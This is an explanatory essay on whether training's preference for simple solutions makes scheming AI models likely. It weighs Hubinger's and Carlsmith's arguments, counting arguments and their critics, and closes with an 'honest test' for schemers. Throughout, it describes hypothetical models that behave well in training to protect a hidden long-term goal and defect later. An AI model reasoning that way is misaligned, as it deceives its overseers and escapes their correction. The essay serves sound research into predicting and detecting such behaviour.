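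Researchers also disagree about whether different datasets strengthen the same direction. In one model, Li and colleagues found a cosine similarity of 0.77 between the misalignment directions from medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those from medical advice and insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model fine-tuned on medical advice made it more misaligned. Nadaf found that persona directions for four subjects, including code, overlapped far more than expected by chance. These results could both be right, because Li and colleagues extracted their directions from fine-tuned models, while Nadaf extracted his before fine-tuning by describing the same speaker as reckless or cautious. Neither result would show that the directions are similar under the metric that training uses.

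Some of these measurements could support a forecast. Drake and Eberstadt ranked four datasets by how much moving along the persona direction lowered the training loss, and the ranking matched the order of their misalignment rates. A random ranking would match one time in 24. Li and colleagues' distances can also be computed before fine-tuning, but they indicate only where misalignment will be strongest if the data causes it, not whether it will.

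## Whether simplicity favours scheming goals

The fine-tuned language models behaved badly as soon as researchers asked them unrelated questions. A scheming model would be harder to catch, because it behaves well in training to serve some other goal later. Many goals could motivate this, and some researchers argue that a preference for simple solutions therefore makes scheming likely. This argument requires a measure of how simple a goal is.

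### The argument, premise by premise

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) called the idea *deceptive alignment* and gave three conditions for it: the model has a goal that extends beyond the next weight update, knows what training selects for, and expects the threat of modification to end eventually. Such a model has a reason to score well now, whatever its goal is, because a low score would lead training to change that goal.

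Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, explains that a deceptive model and a sincerely aligned one behave alike throughout training, so the reward can't distinguish them and inductive bias has to determine which one training produces. He compares this to training a classifier on objects whose colour and shape always go together, and he says that gradient descent always finds the colour detector. Brown and Young's maze agents more often followed shape, which is a reason not to generalize from that example.

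Hubinger considers two ways that inductive bias might work. If path dependence is high, the result depends on the route training takes, as when several fine-tuning runs of the language model BERT on the same data generalize differently. If path dependence is low, all runs end at much the same solution, the simplest one that fits the data. The simplicity argument applies to the low path dependence case, which Hubinger leaned slightly towards in 2022.

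Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examines the argument in most detail. He calls the stretch of time over which training pushes a model to optimize an *episode*, and he compares four kinds of model that could score well:

- one that wants what the designers specified, such as gold coins within the episode
- one that wants something closely correlated with it
- one that wants reward within the episode for its own sake
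- a schemer, which wants something beyond the episode and seeks reward as a means to power

The argument then runs as follows:

1. Scoring well in training helps a model pursue almost any long-term goal, provided that it understands its situation and that the strategy works.
2. A schemer can therefore have almost any long-term goal, while the other models need goals closely tied to the training reward.
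3. The simplest goal in the schemer's wide range is simpler than any goal in the narrow range.
4. Other things being equal, training favours simpler models.
5. Training therefore favours schemers.

Carlsmith has doubts about premise 1. Training might keep changing a schemer's goal even though the schemer behaves well, or scheming might yield too little future power to justify the effort.

Premise 3 doesn't follow from premise 2. The long-term goals don't include the short-term ones, so having more long-term goals to choose from doesn't guarantee that the simplest goal is long-term. Suppose that N long-term goals and one short-term goal have complexities drawn independently from the same distribution. A long-term goal is then the simplest with probability N/(N + 1). But using the same distribution for both kinds of goal is an assumption about the code used to describe them. In a language with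 words for coins and episodes, "get gold coins this episode" could be shorter than every long-term goal. Carlsmith notes that Hubinger himself, writing with others, has called "minimize next-token prediction error" about as simple as the simplest long-term goals.

### Programs, parameters and pointers

On Hubinger's measure, premise 3 compares the lengths of programs. When the gap between two goals is small, the invariance theorem doesn't guarantee that their ranking stays the same across programming languages. Carlsmith mostly counts the network's parameters instead, but that count depends on the architecture. A convolutional network can detect a coin anywhere on the screen with one small filter, while a fully connected layer needs separate weights for each position. "Coin" therefore takes fewer parameters in the first network than in the second, even if both learn to find coins equally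 well.

Counting parameters does give a reason to accept premise 4. A model that uses fewer parameters to represent its goal has more left for tasks that raise its reward. Carlsmith finds this the most compelling reason to think simplicity matters. He contrasts it with the view that training favours simplicity independently of reward.

He then estimates how many parameters a simpler goal could save. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1 percent of them for concepts as complex as honesty, and that it has at least 10,000 such concepts. The average concept then uses at most about a million parameters. A schemer that didn't need the concept of honesty would save at most about a millionth of the model's capacity.

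A scheming goal's advantage in simplicity is probably far smaller than it seems, because a schemer also has to know what its trainers mean by honesty to pass as honest. Once a model has that concept, its goal only has to refer to it, as a line in a program can refer to a stored file without containing a copy.

The length of a pointer to a goal depends on how concepts are indexed. Carlsmith imagines a numbered list of concepts in which the specified goal is at 12,634, reward is at 35,364, and some goal that would motivate scheming is among the first hundred. In binary, those numbers take 14 bits, 16 bits and at most 7 bits, so the pointer to the scheming goal is at least 7 bits shorter than either of the others. If all pointers had the same length, simplicity would not favour any of these goals. If the list put the concepts most used in training first, the specified goal and reward might have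 the shortest pointers.

These are three codes for the same concepts. A code matters here only if it reflects how easily training can connect each concept to the parts of the network that determine actions. Carlsmith calls the picture of pointers and databases a toy model, and says it's unclear why concepts that are simple to represent should also be simple to point to.

To roughly cap the savings, he supposes that the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, about a million billion. An efficient code then needs at most 50 bits on average to point to a concept. If each bit takes one parameter and the pointer to the simplest non-scheming goal is of average length, a schemer saves at most 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model.

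### What fifty parameters are worth

Freeing 50 parameters out of a trillion would hardly raise a model's reward, so the saving is negligible on that account of premise 4. But if training weights goals by 2^(−length), as Solomonoff's universal prior does, then saving 50 bits multiplies a goal's odds by about 10¹⁵. Saving the 7 bits from the numbered list multiplies them by 128.

So the number of parameters saved doesn't show how much simplicity favours scheming goals unless we also know how parameter count affects a model's probability. Carlsmith declines to assume that training selects models in proportion to their simplicity. The random-weights experiments found that probability falls steeply with complexity, but they measured the complexity of whole functions of a few binary inputs by how well their outputs compress. We would need another experiment to find out whether a shorter pointer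 inside a large language model has a similar advantage.

Even if scheming goals vastly outnumber non-scheming ones, a small difference in reward might be enough for training to favour non-schemers. Carlsmith supposes that there are 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every non-scheming one, and that each step of gradient descent can at least halve the set of remaining candidates. A hundred extra steps would then be enough to offset that ratio, and training a very large model may take more than a million. This only works if non-schemers have some advantage that gradient descent can select for.

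Models that don't scheme may have an advantage, because scheming takes extra work. A schemer has to reason from its long-term goal to the usefulness of good behaviour, and keep checking whether the time has come to defect. This reasoning takes time and possibly parameters, which a comparison of goals alone leaves out. According to *Distillation of How Likely is Deceptive Alignment*, a summary of Hubinger's talk, deceptive models are simpler but slower than aligned ones, and penalizing computation is unlikely to be a workable remedy because the resulting models wouldn't be competitive. Carlsmith guesses that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning substantially outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal. He also thinks developers could increase that disadvantage, for instance by putting models under time pressure.

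The simplicity argument also implies that if training selects very hard for simplicity, and the path it takes doesn't matter, a schemer would have the simplest possible long-term goal. Carlsmith uses "maximize hydrogen" as a stand-in for that goal. A model trained only to collect gold coins would then end up with the goal of maximizing hydrogen, which he doubts. One could reply that goals prominent in training become simpler for the model to adopt, but the specified goal and reward are especially prominent, so they would become simpler to adopt too.

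Strong selection for simplicity would also weaken the motive for scheming. A model gains little by behaving well to protect its present goal if it expects training to replace that goal with a simpler one.

Carlsmith concludes that schemers can probably have somewhat simpler goals, but that the difference may be very small. He estimates about a 25 percent chance of scheming in a goal-directed model that understands its situation, is somewhat better than humans and was trained with standard methods. He gives the simplicity argument little weight of its own in that estimate.

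### Counting goals

More of Carlsmith's estimate comes from a related argument that doesn't involve simplicity, which he calls the *strict counting argument*. The argument is that many more possible schemers than non-schemers would score well in training, so without further information we should expect training to produce a schemer. Carlsmith doesn't fully accept it. He points out that most arrangements of car parts aren't a car, but factories still build cars because they don't arrange the parts at random.

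Carlsmith prefers a *hazy counting argument*, in which the large number of possible schemers is a reason to take scheming seriously but doesn't translate directly into a probability. Suppose Bob ate out in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If we don't know what Bob likes, the numbers are some evidence about where he went, but knowing that he likes Mexican food would easily outweigh them. Carlsmith admits that the hazy argument is informal and unprincipled.

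Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject both versions by constructing a parallel argument that leads to a false conclusion. A network is trained to add pairs of four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit the examples has about 430 million digits. Almost all of these functions give wrong answers on nearly every other pair. If training picked a fitting function at random, the network would practically never learn addition, yet networks do learn it.

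Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new data, so inability doesn't explain why they avoid them. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for failing on a separate set of examples. The resulting networks classified their training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data. Many of them were close in weight space to the network that ordinary training found, which classified 98.5 percent of new cases correctly.

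### The principle of indifference

Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to prefer any. But the resulting probabilities depend on how the possibilities are parametrized. In the earlier example of an unknown proportion θ, being indifferent over √θ instead of θ raises the probability that θ is below 0.25 from 0.25 to 0.5. A uniform distribution over √θ is not uniform over θ, because it gives θ a density of 1/(2√θ), which is highest near zero.

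An estimate of how likely scheming is can depend on how an agent's time horizon is parametrized. Suppose an agent values a reward t steps away at γᵗ times its full value, so that its horizon is roughly T = 1/(1 − γ) steps. Suppose also that horizons range from 1 to 1,000 steps and that only a horizon above 100 steps can motivate scheming. A uniform prior over γ gives such horizons a probability of 0.9 percent, while a uniform prior over T gives them 90 percent, even though both priors cover the same set of agents.

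Rathmanner and Hutter give an example with a finite number of outcomes. Someone draws a ball from an urn 1,000 times, putting it back each time, and counts the black ones. We could assign equal probability to each possible count from 0 to 1,000, or to each of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of black and white. Only one sequence is all black, while about 10³⁰⁰ have exactly 500 black balls.

| Question | Indifferent over counts | Indifferent over sequences |
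|---|---|---|
| Probability of 450 to 550 black balls | 10% | 99.9% |
| Probability that all are black | 1 in 1,001 | About 1 in 10³⁰¹ |
| Probability that the last is black, after 999 black balls | 1,000 in 1,001 | 1 in 2 |

The last row is relevant to the addition example. Someone who treats every sequence as equally likely learns nothing about the next ball from 999 black ones, just as someone who treats every function as equally likely learns nothing about new sums from 992 old ones. The no-free-lunch theorems average over functions in the same way. Someone who treats every count of black balls as equally likely does learn, but neither person used evidence to choose what to treat as equally likely.

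Rathmanner and Hutter note that if every hypothesis in a finite set gets equal probability, renaming the hypotheses doesn't change the probabilities. But grouping them differently does. If the candidates are "wants coins", "schemes for hydrogen" and "schemes for helium", scheming gets a probability of two thirds, which drops to half if the last two are merged into "schemes". A network on a real computer has finitely many weight settings, and counting those would settle the grouping. However, this amounts to choosing one particular prior, and training may not follow it.

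*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) makes the same objection using a puzzle by the mathematician Joseph Bertrand. A "random" chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle with probability 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4, depending on whether one picks its endpoints, its distance along a radius or its midpoint. A commenter on the post replies that friendly goals will occupy a tiny share of almost any space of goals, so the choice of space hardly matters. The post's author calls this a counting argument about counting arguments. The author suggests that very few of the possible DNA sequences that produce an animal at least as clever as a mouse would produce legs, but evolution produced legs easily.

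That reply is fair but limited. It shows that a selection process can make a rare property common, but not whether training does this for friendliness. The author accepts that counting provides *some* evidence, though less as the counted space gets further from how training works.

### Counting programs instead of functions

In comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, Hubinger and others replied that the addition example counts the wrong things. They argued for counting programs, or settings of the weights, many of which can compute the same function. More of them compute a simple function because it leaves more bits free to vary.

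Suppose a program is a file of a million bits, and the instructions for addition take up 1,000 of them. The other 999,000 bits can be anything, so about 2⁹⁹⁹⁰⁰⁰ files add correctly. A file that memorizes the 992 answers needs about 14,200 bits to store them, at 14.3 bits per answer. That leaves at most 2⁹⁸⁵⁸⁰⁰ such files, even if we include every way of answering the other sums. Files that add are therefore more common by a factor of about 2¹³²⁰⁰, so by counting, we would now predict that the network will generalize.

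This answers the parody, but it makes counting depend on a code again. One commenter describes counting and simplicity as "two sides of the same coin". "The goal is helpfulness" is a longer specification than "The goal is", but with the shorter one, random bits in the rest of the file determine the goal. If pointing to helpfulness takes b bits, 1 in 2^b random completions gives a helpful model. That is 1 in 128 for 7 bits and about 1 in 10¹⁵ for 50. The earlier problem with addresses applies to b, as it does to any pointer.

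The calculation also assumes that nearly all the other fillings produce competent schemers. The commenter defends this by assuming a system that can already plan and deceive, and knows it is in training. For such a system, behaving well is the best strategy under almost any long-term goal, so training can't eliminate those goals. The commenter accepts that CoinRun agents are nothing like this and doubts that today's language models fit the description. If so, counting gives hardly any evidence about either kind of system.

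Belrose and Pope say that the hazy argument fails for the same reason as the strict one, since there are also "lots of ways" to overfit. Defenders can answer that a sensible person who knew nothing about training should have taken overfitting seriously. The discovery that networks generalize is evidence about what training favours, but it counts against scheming only if schemers lack the favoured property. A schemer doesn't obviously lack it, because it pursues the same goal during and after training and acts differently only because its opportunities differ.

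Among other arguments, Belrose and Pope say that networks favour functions whose output changes slowly with the input, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically on a subtle cue. This is the right kind of evidence, but it also depends on the parametrization. Teney and colleagues found that changing the activation function can weaken or remove this preference. A cue that is subtle in the text of a prompt may also be large in the network's internal features. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less, about 250 times lower than Carlsmith's estimate, although his is conditional on a particular kind of model.

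### Whether there is a goal to count

To save the principle of indifference, the philosopher Michael Huemer has proposed that when one variable explains another, we should apply the principle only to the explanatory variable. We would then choose the parametrization based on cause and effect. This would permit counting goals if a model had a separate "goal slot" whose contents determined its behaviour.

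Belrose and Pope don't accept Huemer's rule, and they also deny that networks will have a separate slot for a goal. They argue that keeping a general-purpose planner apart from its goal is inefficient because the planner can't specialize. In their view, a goal is a compact description of behaviour that comes out of many learned habits. On that account, counting possible goals is a poor way to predict what a network will do, because goals summarize its behaviour rather than cause it.

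If goals are descriptions of behaviour, one might still pick out an agent's goal as the simplest description that fits. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that simplicity can't do this on its own. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a *planner* p, a rule that turns rewards into behaviour. The planner contains all the agent's skills, mistakes and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy π = p(R), and many pairs give the same policy. For an agent that always runs to the right-hand end, they include:

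- a competent planner with a reward for reaching the end
- a planner that wrongly takes the end to be where the coin is, with a reward for coins
- a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward for doing exactly what the agent does
- a planner that always takes the *worst* action, with that last reward reversed
- a planner that ignores rewards and simply follows the policy, with a reward of zero everywhere

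The last three pairs are useless as accounts of what the agent wants, but they are very simple. A short fixed piece of code turns a program for π into any of them, so each has complexity at most K(π) + c. Running the planner in any fitting pair on its reward produces π, so no fitting pair can be simpler than K(π) − c′. These three are therefore within c + c′ bits of the simplest possible pair. A sensible description will probably be longer, because it has to add information about which parts of the behaviour are aims and which are mistakes.

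More data can't fix this, because Armstrong and Mindermann's pairs agree in every situation, whereas moving the coin reveals whether an agent follows coins or runs right. The choice among the pairs doesn't matter for predicting the same agent, but it does when the planner changes. If the agent learns where the coin really is, the first description on the list predicts that it will keep running, and the second predicts that it will turn back for the coin. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs assumptions that neither behaviour nor simplicity supplies.

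### What simplicity does in recent forecasts

Later work on predicting AI motivations gives simplicity a smaller role. The *behavioural selection model*, a 2025 framework, starts with the patterns of computation inside an AI system that influence its actions. A pattern gains influence if the actions it causes lead training to strengthen it. To compare motivations, a forecaster diagrams causes and effects and works out how much each motivation would contribute to its own selection.

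In the simplest version of the diagram, three kinds of motivation do as well as possible. One is seeking reward, or something else that directly brings about selection. Another is scheming, because a schemer has to get selected to have influence later. The third is a patchwork of narrower motives that together produce high-reward behaviour, such as passing tests in one setting and pleasing a grader in another. The motivation the developers intended can do worse than all three if the reward is flawed.

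Simplicity is one of several influences on which motivation training finds, along with the number of possible motivations of each kind, speed, and whatever the system learned in pre-training. A general motive may take fewer parameters than a patchwork of situation-specific habits, but this favours reward-seeking as much as scheming. If a schemer never has occasion in training to do anything but seek reward, a network without the machinery for making exceptions would be simpler and score just as well, so simplicity could even turn the schemer into a reward-seeker. Speed favours the patchwork, since situation-specific habits need less reasoning.

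The framework treats these influences like a Bayesian prior and selection like evidence. It is therefore more modest than an argument that training will produce whichever goal is simplest. The prior matters most where selection doesn't favour one goal over another, but the framework gives no numbers for weighing simplicity against speed or pre-training. It may be little help if training is strongly path-dependent, for example if a system learns early on to avoid one kind of cheating and never tries it again.

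Researchers could also look for motivations directly. *From personas to intentions* proposes using a model's behaviour, its explanations and traces of its internal activity to reconstruct the principles it implicitly follows. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem arises when an observer has only behaviour as evidence, so internal evidence could help, but someone would still have to decide which internal patterns count as aims.

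Developers can separate some of the candidates with an "honest test", in which they credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful. A model that wants reward should accept, even if it knows the developers will then retrain it. A schemer that wants to reach deployment has a reason to refuse, and so does a sincerely aligned model.
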